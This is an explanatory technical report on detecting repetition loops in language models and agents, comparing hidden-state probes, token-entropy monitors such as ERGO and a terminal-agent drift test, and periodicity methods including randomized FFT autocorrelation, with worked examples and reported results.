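# Detecting reasoning loops in language models: hidden states compared with token entropy and periodicity

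## What a reasoning loop is and what a monitor can read

A reasoning loop is a stretch of a language model's output that keeps repeating the same words, idea or action without making progress on the task. Loops waste computation, because the model often continues until it reaches a length limit, and they tend to accompany failure. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without loops in six Qwen3 and Gemini models. On average, 59.5% of the runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of those without. Hard tasks may well cause both the loops and the failures, so the gap does not measure how much looping itself contributes to failure.

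A monitor is a program that checks a model as it runs and signals when a loop has begun or seems about to begin. Some monitors use the output, meaning the text and its token probabilities. Others use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, because these may show signs of a loop before the text does.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are adjusted by a setting called temperature. Near 0, sampling behaves like greedy decoding, while higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable. Sebastian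 Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that nothing in this procedure checks for a repeated paragraph. Each copied phrase becomes part of the context for the next prediction and can make another copy more probable.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, from the vectors the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. A small model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers therefore produces 9,216 numbers per token. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token.

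Nobody can read such a vector by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in it. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and an offset, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

*Circular Reasoning* (2026), for instance, trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of repetitive passages from those of normal ones. Such classifiers, called probes, take little compute to run but overfit easily. A linear probe with 768 weights and an offset can perfectly separate almost any 769 examples, however they are labeled. A perfect score on the training examples therefore means very little, and the probe has to be tested on examples not used in training.

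Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in the mathematical reasoning of four such models, and steps that reflect on earlier reasoning often made up a third of the total or more. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a command line. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and updates its record of the task, then repeats the cycle. Each round of this cycle is called a step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as ending when the task is complete or when the agent hits a bound, such as a timeout or a maximum number of turns. Without an effective bound, the cycle can run forever. Because repeating the cycle is normal for an agent, a monitor has to find the rounds that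 achieve nothing.

### Verbatim, semantic and action loops

A verbatim loop repeats the same token sequence, exactly or almost exactly:

> The remainder is 4, so let me check the remainder. The remainder is 4, so let me check the remainder. The remainder is 4, so let me check

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes this failure as especially visible in long chats, in small models run locally, and in quantized models, whose weights are rounded to save memory.

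A semantic loop keeps coming back to the same ideas in different words without getting closer to the goal:

> The parcel has to arrive before noon, so the early trains matter. An afternoon train would come too late, which leaves the morning. Noon is the limit, then, and I should look at what leaves in the morning.

No long phrase recurs here, but the text never reaches the step of looking up a train. Defining such a loop requires some notion of progress. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses a definition that ignores wording, in which a trace loops if the model repeatedly resumes from a line of reasoning that it has already found to be wrong. Among failed attempts at AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, 83% of traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped under greedy decoding, compared with 44% from a model with 14 billion. With nucleus sampling,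 which draws at random from only the more likely tokens, the rates were 48% and 28%. The definition also covers verbatim loops through a rejected argument, so these rates don't measure semantic looping alone.

An action loop is an agent's repetition of the same or equivalent tool calls without new information or progress:

> `open("report.csv")` → file not found; `open("report.csv")` → file not found; `open("./report.csv")` → file not found

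A rule that compares calls as text catches the second call but misses the third, which asks for the same file under another spelling. A monitor should also compare the results. Chen and colleagues count a repeated call as looping only if it returns the same observation as before, so their rule doesn't flag an agent that checks a job's status and gets "40% done" and later "70% done". It would still flag an agent that sensibly waits on a job and gets "running" both times.

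All of these have to be set against useful revisiting:

> 17 × 24 = 408. Check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. Now divide by 6.

A model may repeat a calculation, confirm the first result, and move on. Long and colleagues separate rethinking, in which the model changes its strategy, from rechecking, in which it verifies a result it already has. GPT-5 labelled roughly 85–95% of rechecks as only confirming the earlier result and the rest as correcting an error. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined successive candidate answers within a trace. Across eight models, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer.

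A monitor that cut off nearly all revisiting could lose the rare cases where revisiting greatly improves the chance of a correct answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* forced models through extra rounds of reflection and found that the estimated chance of a correct answer sometimes rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds. In other traces it stayed flat or fell.

Reading a model's hidden states may not be enough to tell harmful repetition from harmless repetition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) broke hidden states down into separate features and found some whose activation jumps when a model starts repeating endlessly and stays high throughout. Unexpectedly, harmless repetition activated the same features.

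### What a monitor can read, and who has access

The most accessible signal is the identity of the tokens, since anyone who can see the text can search it for repeats. But closed reasoning models may hide the chain of thought, where much of the looping happens. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says, in its advice on the GPT-5.6 models, that the API returns reasoning items in encrypted form by default. Customers can send these items back to continue a conversation but cannot search them for loops.

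Next-token probabilities come second in accessibility. The usual summary of them is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens. If each has probability 0.25, then $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$ nats, the maximum for four options. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the favourite contributes about 0.030 and the others about 0.046 apiece, so $H \approx 0.168$ nats. The decoding rule might pick the same token in both cases. The printed text would then be identical, and only a monitor that has the probabilities could tell a near-certain choice from a toss-up. Entropy discards the identity of the tokens, however. A model that recites the alphabet is as certain of its next token as a model stuck in a loop.

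Fewer people can see a model's token probabilities than can see its text. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. Outside customers therefore cannot run an entropy monitor on either model. The company that hosts a model can run one, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

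Only the same hosts and users of open-weight models can read hidden states. These are the richest signal in the sense that the last layer's hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so a monitor that reads it can in principle detect whatever an entropy monitor can at the same token. The hidden states follow from the weights and the preceding tokens, so anyone with both can recompute them from a saved transcript. A probe therefore has no information beyond what the weights and text provide, but the hidden states may hold that information in a form that is much easier to use than the raw text. Each experiment has to test whether they do by running a text-based detector on the same data.

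An agent's actions are the tool calls, their arguments and the results. The agent's operator can normally record them, even with a closed model, because the operator's own software runs the tools. Monitors in practical use mostly read nothing beyond these actions. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), popular agent frameworks rely on hand-written rules and step counts, and none of the three it surveys reads hidden states. One of them, LangGraph, halts an agent after 25 steps by default.

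### Why models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the causes of looping. They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

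That rule is strict on purpose. When the researchers relaxed it to 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the rate for the model QwQ-32B at temperature 0 rose from 4% to 49%. They manually checked responses that only the looser rule flagged, and nearly all were false positives, such as ordinary reuse of a long algebraic expression. Tightening the original rule to 60 occurrences changed most rates by a few percentage points, though one model's rate fell from 37% to 22%.

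Every model looped at low temperature, and looping declined as temperature rose. Size mattered as well. Of the models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of its R1 model, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses at temperature 0 and the one with 32 billion in 37%. Training a smaller student model on a larger teacher's output is known as distillation, and here it produced the most telling comparison: OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, its teacher QwQ-32B in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues put the difference down to errors in learning. (The 20 responses at temperature 0 are nearly deterministic copies of one another, which makes the effective sample closer to 60 problems per model than to 1,200 responses.)

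They propose two ways in which such errors cause loops, one of which they call risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in the training text the next step is progress 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but the step forward is hard because the student cannot tell which of $n$ plausible candidates is right. The student does best in training by giving returning a probability of 0.3 and each candidate $0.7/n$. With five candidates, each gets only 0.14, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time, although the teacher would have moved forward.

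To test this, they trained a small model from scratch to walk through graphs in which five paths leave a central node and one of them leads to the goal. Under greedy decoding, the model kept moving back and forth between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. Raising the temperature removed most of this repetition but did not correct the learning error. In a variant whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.74 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

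The other cause is that errors persist over time. When several next steps are equally good, a trained model tends to favour one or two slightly, and the same ones each time the decision comes up. In a second version of the graph task, in which every path deserved equal probability, greedy decoding revisited the most popular path 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%. The model's second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits, which suggests that the model was not merely copying its own earlier choice.

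Repetition then makes further repetition more likely. In two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began, and the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. This suggests that low entropy may be a better sign of an established loop than of an approaching one, though two traces are weak evidence.

The graph experiments isolate mechanisms that could produce loops but do not prove that the same mechanisms dominate in large models, as Pipis and colleagues acknowledge. They had to retrain the graph models after a reader found an error in how training handled padding. The figures above are the corrected ones, and the error did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

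The 30-token rule catches only verbatim loops. It misses semantic loops, in which a model repeats the same reasoning in different words, however long they last. The study includes examples of these. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly explained, in varying words, that each pair of letters forms a word in alphabetical order, and only later began repeating a single sentence. On another, it derived the same contradiction about six times before trying something else. *Circular Reasoning*, whose benchmark LoopBench collects such failures, also reports that semantic loops come before verbatim repetition. If that order is common, a detector of semantic loops could warn of verbatim ones.

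### How to score a detector

Most detectors output a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen looping run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two looping runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the looping run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

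Whoever uses a detector has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of healthy runs that trigger one. When loops are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 20 out of 1,000 runs loop, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises 49 false alarms. Even if it catches all 20 loops, about 70% of its alarms are wrong.

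Lead time is how far an alarm comes before loop onset, measured in tokens, sentences or turns. It depends heavily on where a study places the onset. Suppose a model repeats a 30-token block back to back, and tokens are counted from the start of the first copy. A rule that requires 20 occurrences is met at token 600. An alarm at token 300 is 300 tokens early if onset is when the rule is met, and 270 tokens late if onset is the start of the second copy.

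## Fourier analysis and other tests for repeating tokens

A verbatim loop repeats the same tokens at a fixed interval, so a program can detect one by comparing the text with a copy of itself shifted by some number of tokens and counting the positions where the two match. Few positions match in ordinary prose, but if the model is repeating a 12-token sentence, nearly all of them match when the shift is 12.

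### Counting matches at every distance

Number the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$. The count of matches at distance $k$ is

$$m_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k} [x_i = x_{i+k}]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. This count is the sequence's autocorrelation at distance $k$, and dividing it by the $n-k$ pairs gives the share that match. Take the loop ABCDABCDABCD, in which each letter stands for one token. It has 12 tokens and therefore 8 pairs that lie 4 places apart, and all 8 match. No pair matches at distances 1, 2 or 3.

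The length of the cycle isn't known in advance, so a monitor has to compare tokens at every possible distance. For a text of 30,000 tokens, the maximum length that Pipis and colleagues allowed, this takes about 450 million comparisons. A fast Fourier transform (FFT) can do the same job in time proportional to $n \log n$, which for this text is about 450,000 times a small constant. But the FFT adds and multiplies numbers, and token numbers are arbitrary labels. A vocabulary might list "cat" as 9,246 and "remainder" as 9,247 even though the words are unrelated.

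The way round this is to give each vocabulary item a random value. Atallah, Chyzak and Dumas, in *An Algorithm for Estimating all Matches Between Two Strings*, did so with complex numbers, for string matching in general. Baba, Tanaka and colleagues (2003), in *A Generalization of FFT Algorithms for String Matching*, describe a simpler version that uses only +1 and −1. The program tosses a coin once for each vocabulary item $v$ to choose its value $r(v)$, and uses that value wherever the token occurs. It then computes

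$$S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k} r(x_i)\, r(x_{i+k})$$

If the two tokens in a pair are the same, their values are the same, so the product is always 1. If the tokens differ, the four combinations of signs are equally likely. Two give a product of 1 and two give −1, so the average is 0. So, on average, $S_k$ equals the number of matches.

Suppose the coin gives +1 to A, C and D and −1 to B. The loop becomes + − + + + − + + + − + +, and the sums at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −1, 0, 1 and 8. The true counts are 0, 0, 0 and 8.

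The coin tosses must be independent, and Atallah and colleagues stress the equivalent condition for their own version. If the program instead assigned +1 to exactly half the tokens and −1 to the rest, two different tokens would get opposite values more than half the time, and the estimate would be too low. With four tokens, the average product of a non-matching pair would be −1/3 instead of 0, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 the bias would be negligible.

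The FFT then computes all the sums at once:

1. Replace every token by its value and append $n$ zeros, so that the end of the text does not wrap round and overlap with the beginning.
2. Apply the FFT, which rewrites the sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a size and a starting point.
3. Square the size of each wave and discard its starting point.
4. Apply the transform in reverse. The number at position $k$ of the result is $S_k$.

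This works because multiplying a sequence by every shifted copy of itself is a convolution, which the FFT turns into multiplication at each frequency.

### How the noise grows

The price of random values is noise. Baba and colleagues derive its exact variance for a text and a pattern, and the formula carries over to a text and its own shifted copy:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_k) = \sum_{a \neq b} \rho(a,b)\,[\rho(a,b) + \rho(b,a)]$$

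Here $\rho(a,b)$ counts the positions where token $b$ comes $k$ tokens after token $a$. Matching pairs do not appear in the sum, so they add no noise. At distance 4, the ABCD loop gives exactly 8, however the coin tosses turn out.

If every non-matching pair combines different tokens, the variance equals the number of such pairs, $N$, and the typical error is $\sqrt{N}$. That is 10% of the pairs when $N$ is 100 and 1% when $N$ is 10,000. The error grows with the length of the text, but the number of matches in a loop grows faster, so a long loop stands out. When the same combination keeps recurring, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and in the worst case the typical error is as large as $N$. Real text lies between these two cases because common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, are often paired with each other.

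Averaging $R$ separate sets of coin tosses divides the typical error by $\sqrt{R}$. Atallah and colleagues tested their version on material including genes, literature and encoded music, and found that three sets were typically enough for patterns longer than 32 or 64 bytes. Methods of this kind can also give an exact count without randomness. Baba and colleagues proved that this takes at least one transform fewer than the number of different symbols, so a passage with 200 different tokens would need at least 199.

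Loops cause the worst noise because they pair the same few tokens repeatedly. In the 12-token example, the variance at distance 1 is 3² + 3² + 3² + 2² = 31, so the typical error is 5.6, even though none of the 11 pairs actually match. In one of eight draws, A, B, C and D all get the same sign, and the text seems to match perfectly at every distance. A monitor relying on this draw would correctly detect a loop but get the cycle length wrong. It can correct this with little computation by comparing the actual tokens at the few distances with the highest estimates.

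### Fourier analysis of generated text

*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) computes the autocorrelation of generated text at distances from 1 to 100 words, then applies the Fourier transform to the result. A loop that repeats every 4 words produces autocorrelation peaks at 4, 8, 12 and so on, which the transform converts into a few strong frequencies. For both models in the study, the strongest frequency weakened abruptly at a temperature of about 0.8, and at a temperature of 1 the text was no longer periodic. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' finding that looping declines as temperature rises. The study gives no false positive rate because it compares temperatures rather than comparing looping runs with healthy ones.

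Randomized Fourier analysis of a model's tokens is usually called SpecRA. The only description of it available for this report is in *The cognitive companion*, by Rafflesia Khan and Nafiul Islam Khan, whose own experiment concerns hidden states. The paper describes SpecRA as using a randomized FFT to look for periodic patterns in token sequences in $O(n \log n)$ time. Its reference for SpecRA has a placeholder instead of the paper's identifier, and searches did not find the original. The same bibliography gives the looping study by Pipis and colleagues a different title and different co-authors, so the SpecRA entry may also contain errors. This report therefore has no results for SpecRA, whose choice of random values and thresholds may differ from the method above.

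### Changes that break the period

Small changes to the ABCD loop show what a periodicity test can tolerate:

| Sequence | Matches at distance 4 | Matches at other distances |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD ABCD ABCD | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 at distance 8 |
| ABC1 ABC2 ABC3 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 at distance 8 |
| ABCD AXBCD ABCD | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 at distance 5, 4 of 4 at distance 9 |
| ABCD EFGH IJKL | 0 of 8 | none |

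In the second row, the last token of each cycle is an increasing counter, as in a numbered list. The peak is lower but still obvious because the other tokens repeat every cycle.

Inserting a word disrupts the matches more, even though it is a smaller change. In the third row, the X shifts the rest of the text by one place. The later part still repeats at distance 4, but the first and second cycles are now mostly 5 apart, and neither distance has more than half its pairs matching. At distance 9, the first cycle lines up with the last, and all four remaining pairs match. But four pairs are very little evidence, and a monitor that only considers distances up to half the length of the text would not test distance 9.

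An inserted token lowers the match rate less when the loop has more undisturbed cycles. If ABCD repeats 100 times with a single X inserted in the middle, 392 of the 397 pairs of tokens at distance 4 still match. Insertions therefore matter most in the first few cycles, when an alarm would be most useful, and in loops whose wording changes slightly each time. A monitor can also count how often a phrase occurs, as Pipis and colleagues did with their 30-token rule. The distance between copies then doesn't matter, but each copy has to contain 30 unbroken tokens.

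In the last row, each cycle expresses the same idea in entirely new words, so no tokens match at any distance. Real paraphrases share some common words, but those words also recur in healthy text. Better random values or a longer text would not help, because the test relies on matching tokens and this row has none.

### Three simpler detectors

Detecting short cycles doesn't require an FFT. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made language models smaller by deleting layers, then retrained them on the smaller models' own outputs. Many of those outputs were useless. After they removed a quarter of the 4 billion parameters in a Qwen3 model, 84% of its responses to 192 prompts ended in repetition. They wanted to detect such endings during training and shorten the outputs accordingly.

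Their detector reads the last 512 tokens and compares each token with the one $p$ places earlier, for every period $p$ from 1 to 10. This takes about 5,000 comparisons. It keeps a period only if at least 90% of the last 32 comparisons match. For each remaining period, it extends the repetitive tail backwards for as long as the overall agreement stays at 90% or more. It reports a severe loop if the tail has at least 128 tokens, or if it has at least 64 tokens and makes up at least 30% of the tokens examined. The detector also requires at least three cycles, but this never changes the result because 64 tokens always contain more than six cycles of 10 tokens or fewer.

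Comparing shifted tokens works even if the output stops in the middle of a cycle. The 90% threshold allows an occasional change, but it is too strict for a four-token cycle with a counter, where only 75% of the pairs match. In a 10-token cycle with one counter, the last 32 comparisons contain either three mismatches (90.6% agreement, which passes) or four (87.5%, which fails), depending on where the text stops. The detector misses cycles longer than 10 tokens, and many ordinary sentences are longer than that. In a long output, the loop also has to run for well over 100 tokens before the detector reports it.

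When Zhang and colleagues used the detector to set the length of the outputs, training took 8.5 hours instead of 11.1, and the resulting model was about as good. The experiment tested the training method, so it provides little evidence of how often the detector is wrong.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, for which human checks are available. The paper studies Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to loop when asked for long factual lists such as the 88 constellations. An output counts as a tight loop if it ends with a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeated exactly at least three times. This test can detect a loop from as few as 15 tokens, but it misses loops in which the text changes slightly between repeats. In one output, the model listed constellations as "Volans Australis Septentrionalis Meridionalis" followed by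 a long run of "Minor". The test did not count this as a loop because the line number changed each time and the last word differed on some lines.

A second rule covers part of this gap. It removes list numbers, capital letters and extra spaces, and reports a loop if four lines in a row are then identical. This catches a list in which entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans", but not lines whose endings vary. (Lazaridis and colleagues also wrote a backup check for repeated strings of characters, which catches the "Minor" lines, but it decided none of their reported results.)

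To test the two rules together, the researchers had reviewers judge 81 outputs without seeing the detector's verdicts. The reviewers found repetition in 44, of which the detector caught 36. It also raised false alarms on 5 of the other 37. The eight outputs it missed all contained long repeated blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or varied from one repetition to the next. The researchers had chosen the sample partly by the detector's verdicts, so these figures do not measure its error rates in ordinary use. The reviewers' first judgements agreed on only 69 of the 81 outputs.

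On the same sample, a detector from another project, Antidoom, caught 26 of the 44 and raised one false alarm, so it seemed more cautious than the Gemma detector. However, on 400 outputs from a Qwen3.5 model, it flagged 181 and the Gemma detector flagged only 74. The counts differ so much that a reported loop rate means little unless the detection rule is also given. Nobody labelled the 400 outputs by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate.

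A model that repeats exact tokens less often may also be failing in a different way. Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to suppress loops, then let it write for up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Among 48 runs on difficult lists, those ending in a detected loop fell from 26 to 12, but those in which the model kept correcting itself in new words until it hit the limit rose from 6 to 26. These two kinds of failure together rose from 32 to 38, although a monitor that searched only for repeated tokens would have recorded an improvement.

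Computer code often repeats its structure while its content changes, so it needs a different approach. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, give the example of a model that writes one `elif` branch after another, each with a new condition and new statements. Each branch follows the same rule of Python's grammar, which is `elif`, a test, a colon and a block of code. As the model writes, their method translates the code into these grammar elements and looks for repetition among them. The same idea would solve the problem caused by the counter in the example above. If every number is replaced with the single symbol "number", ABC1 ABC2 ABC3 matches in all 8 pairs.

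The method finds repeats with a suffix array, which lists every ending of the sequence in alphabetical order. Endings that begin alike become neighbours, and a second array records how many elements each pair of neighbours shares at the start. In ABCDABCDABCD, the endings that start at positions 5 and 9 are neighbours and share four elements. Those positions are also four places apart, so the two copies of ABCD are adjacent and the method counts them as a loop. In ABCDAXBCDABCD, it would also find ABCD at the beginning and the end, but it would reject these copies because they are not adjacent. The procedure takes $O(n \log n)$ time and works for cycles of any length.

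When Dong and colleagues detect a loop, they let the model continue but multiply the score of the tokens that would extend the loop by 0.9 for each repetition so far, which leaves 59% after five repetitions and 12% after 20. This allows a short chain of branches but makes an endless one increasingly unlikely. They tested the method with CodeLlama-7B on 512 prompts from programming benchmarks, chosen because they had led language models to repeat themselves. With greedy decoding, the model never stopped by itself within the 1,024-token limit, and 45.5% of its programs compiled. With the penalty, it stopped in 91.2% of cases and 80.5% of its programs compiled. The experiment measures detection and penalty together, on prompts where repetition was expected, so it does not provide a false positive rate. The method also improved results on two ordinary programming benchmarks, which suggests that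 it does little harm to normal code.

### Tables, boilerplate and recurring decimals

Much correct text is periodic. For example, the table row `| Oslo | 14 | yes |` has eight tokens if each word, number, bar and line break is one token. If the next row changes only the city and the number, 6 of the 8 tokens match. This is the same share as in the loop with a counter, so no threshold on the share of matches can separate the table from the loop. Standard clauses in a contract and software tests that differ only in their inputs cause the same problem.

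Recurring decimals are harder still, because the repetition is exact. The fraction 1/7 is 0.142857142857..., with a cycle of six digits. If a user asks for the first 18 decimals and the model writes one token per digit, the correct answer meets the exact-period rule for Gemma. A correct answer to a request for 200 decimals would also trigger the detector in *ShortOPD*. But endless digits can also be a real failure, and only the user's request distinguishes the two cases. *Circular Reasoning* includes numerical loops as one of the two types in its benchmark.

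Removing superficial differences helps find loops but also creates false alarms. Some Gemma outputs on constellations contained a sensible check of which letters had no entries, ending with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". Without their labels, these items are identical, so the detector counted them as a loop. This happened in 8 of the 48 long runs of the unedited 31-billion-parameter model, and all 8 went on to give a complete list and stop normally. Lazaridis and colleagues found the errors by reading the outputs and corrected their counts. In the audit of 81 outputs, four of the five false alarms had a similar cause, and the fifth was a long line of separator characters.

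Checking for repetition only at the end of the text removes some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues require the repetition to reach the last token, so a table followed by a normal closing paragraph does not count. This rule works much better on finished outputs than on those still being generated. A monitor that runs during generation will at some point check a text that ends mid-table, which can look the same as a loop. The monitor could wait for more rows, but that would delay the alarm.

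False alarms matter most when the monitor automatically interferes with the output. A repetition penalty is an extreme case because it makes every token already used less likely to appear again, even when the repetition is correct. Lazaridis and colleagues set the penalty to 1.30 and asked the Gemma model E4B 30 times for a long program in Rust. At least 20 of the programs were corrupted. The programs needed the command `writeln!` repeatedly, and once the penalty made it too unlikely, the model wrote `writable!`, which does not exist.

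## Two entropy monitors that look for opposite changes

A monitor that tracks next-token entropy does not rely on matching tokens, so it might catch loops that change their wording, and might react before anything has repeated. But it is hard to know which change in entropy to look for. One system flags a sudden rise, and another flags a gradual fall.

### ERGO: an alarm when entropy rises

*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) addresses conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. Language models do much worse in these conversations than when they get the whole task in one message. An earlier study by Philippe Laban and others put the average drop at 39%. ERGO tries to detect when a model has lost track of the task, then restarts it with a cleaner prompt.

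After each reply, the program averages the entropy of the reply's $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{H}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

It raises an alarm if this average exceeds that of the previous reply by more than a threshold $\tau$. For example, if three replies average 0.20, 0.22 and 0.35 and the threshold is 0.1, it raises the alarm at the third. The model then rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, and a copy of the model with no memory of the conversation answers it. The conversation continues from that answer. This discards the model's earlier replies, along with any mistakes or useful work in them.

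Khalid and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model. They measured how much entropy rose between turns on about 80 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and chose a percentile of those rises close to the model's usual score on such problems. GPT-4.1 scores about 90%, so its threshold was the 90th percentile. The largest 10% of rises are meant to mark the cases in which the model fails, but matching the two percentages does not show that they are the same cases.

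The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. A threshold of 0.03 is very low because a few tokens account for most of the average. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, and that most high-entropy tokens are transition words. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the top 0.5% of tokens in two mathematical reasoning datasets had entropies above about 1.55 or 1.60. In a 50-token reply, one token with an entropy of 1.6 raises the average by 0.032, which would be enough to trigger a reset for Llama.

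Khalid and colleagues tested five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1) on five tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software interfaces, captions for tables, and answers to school maths problems. They ran each question three times, using 100 questions per task, or 50 for the captions. ERGO raised the models' average score from 43 to 67 out of 100, and the average relative improvement was 56.6%. The models averaged 69 when they received the whole task at once.

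However, the scores without ERGO came from Laban's study, and the resets may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o had a reset about once every 51 messages. A question takes about six messages, so only about 12% of conversations would have had a reset. A reset can only affect its own conversation, which would limit the gain to about 12 points, but GPT-4o gained more than 20. Some tasks may have had far more frequent resets than the average. Otherwise, part of the gain must come from other differences between the new and old runs.

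A smaller experiment tested whether the timing of resets mattered by comparing ERGO with random resets and with resets after every five messages. It used Llama on three tasks with 50 questions each. On the calls to software interfaces, ERGO gained 12.5 points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for fixed ones, and used fewer resets than either. This is good evidence for the entropy signal, though it comes from one small model. On the database queries, ERGO gained 40 points and fixed resets gained 26, but ERGO reset the model 96 times and the fixed schedule only 44, so its advantage may come from resetting more often.

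OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which makes the entropy estimates too low when the model is unsure. Suppose those 20 tokens cover 90% of the probability and 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. The estimate then leaves out the 0.92 nats that the 1,000 tokens contribute. When one token has nearly all the probability, as in an established loop, the estimate leaves out almost nothing. The limit is therefore a bigger problem for a monitor that looks for rises in entropy than for one that looks for falls.

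Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on models that become confused as a task unfolds. They did not test it on loops, which are a different failure.

### Terminal agents: an alarm when entropy falls

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, look for the opposite change, a fall in entropy. Terminal agents type commands into a computer's command line, and the researchers computed action entropy from the probabilities of the tokens in an agent's actions. In runs that ended in an action loop, action entropy drifted below its level in healthy runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. The agents seemed to become increasingly certain of their next action over that period. Action entropy is different from tool-call entropy, which is computed from which tools the agent uses. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) treats a spike in tool-call entropy as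 a sign of incoherent behaviour, including loops.

To detect the drift, the monitor keeps a sliding window of recent entropy values, adding the newest and dropping the oldest at each turn. It then uses a Mann–Whitney U test to compare the window with baseline values from runs that did not loop. The test pairs each recent value with each baseline value and counts the pairs in which the recent value is lower.

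Suppose the recent values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 and the baseline values are 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. If each recent value is paired with each baseline value, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs. This share, 0.92, is calculated like an AUROC. If the two groups came from the same source, all 35 ways of dividing the seven ranks between them would be equally likely. Only two of the 35 give a count of 11 or more, so a result this extreme would occur by chance 5.7% of the time. Because the test uses only the order of the values, one extreme value has little effect, and the values don't have to follow a bell curve.

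A monitor that repeats this test throughout a run needs a stricter threshold than a single test does. If a healthy agent works for 200 turns and the monitor tests each separate block of 10 turns, it runs 20 tests. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of such runs will raise at least one. Neighbouring turns also tend to resemble each other, so the test underestimates the chance of a false alarm. Entropy may also fall as a run gets longer, even when nothing is wrong. In that case, a baseline taken from early turns would make every long run look like a developing loop.

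Duan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent loops. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's choices more random, and summarization replaces its history with a shorter account. Both reduced the share of runs that looped:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature removed about 40% of the looping in Qwen, but even the better method removed less than a fifth of it in Klear. Summarization prevented fewer loops than adaptive temperature but better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

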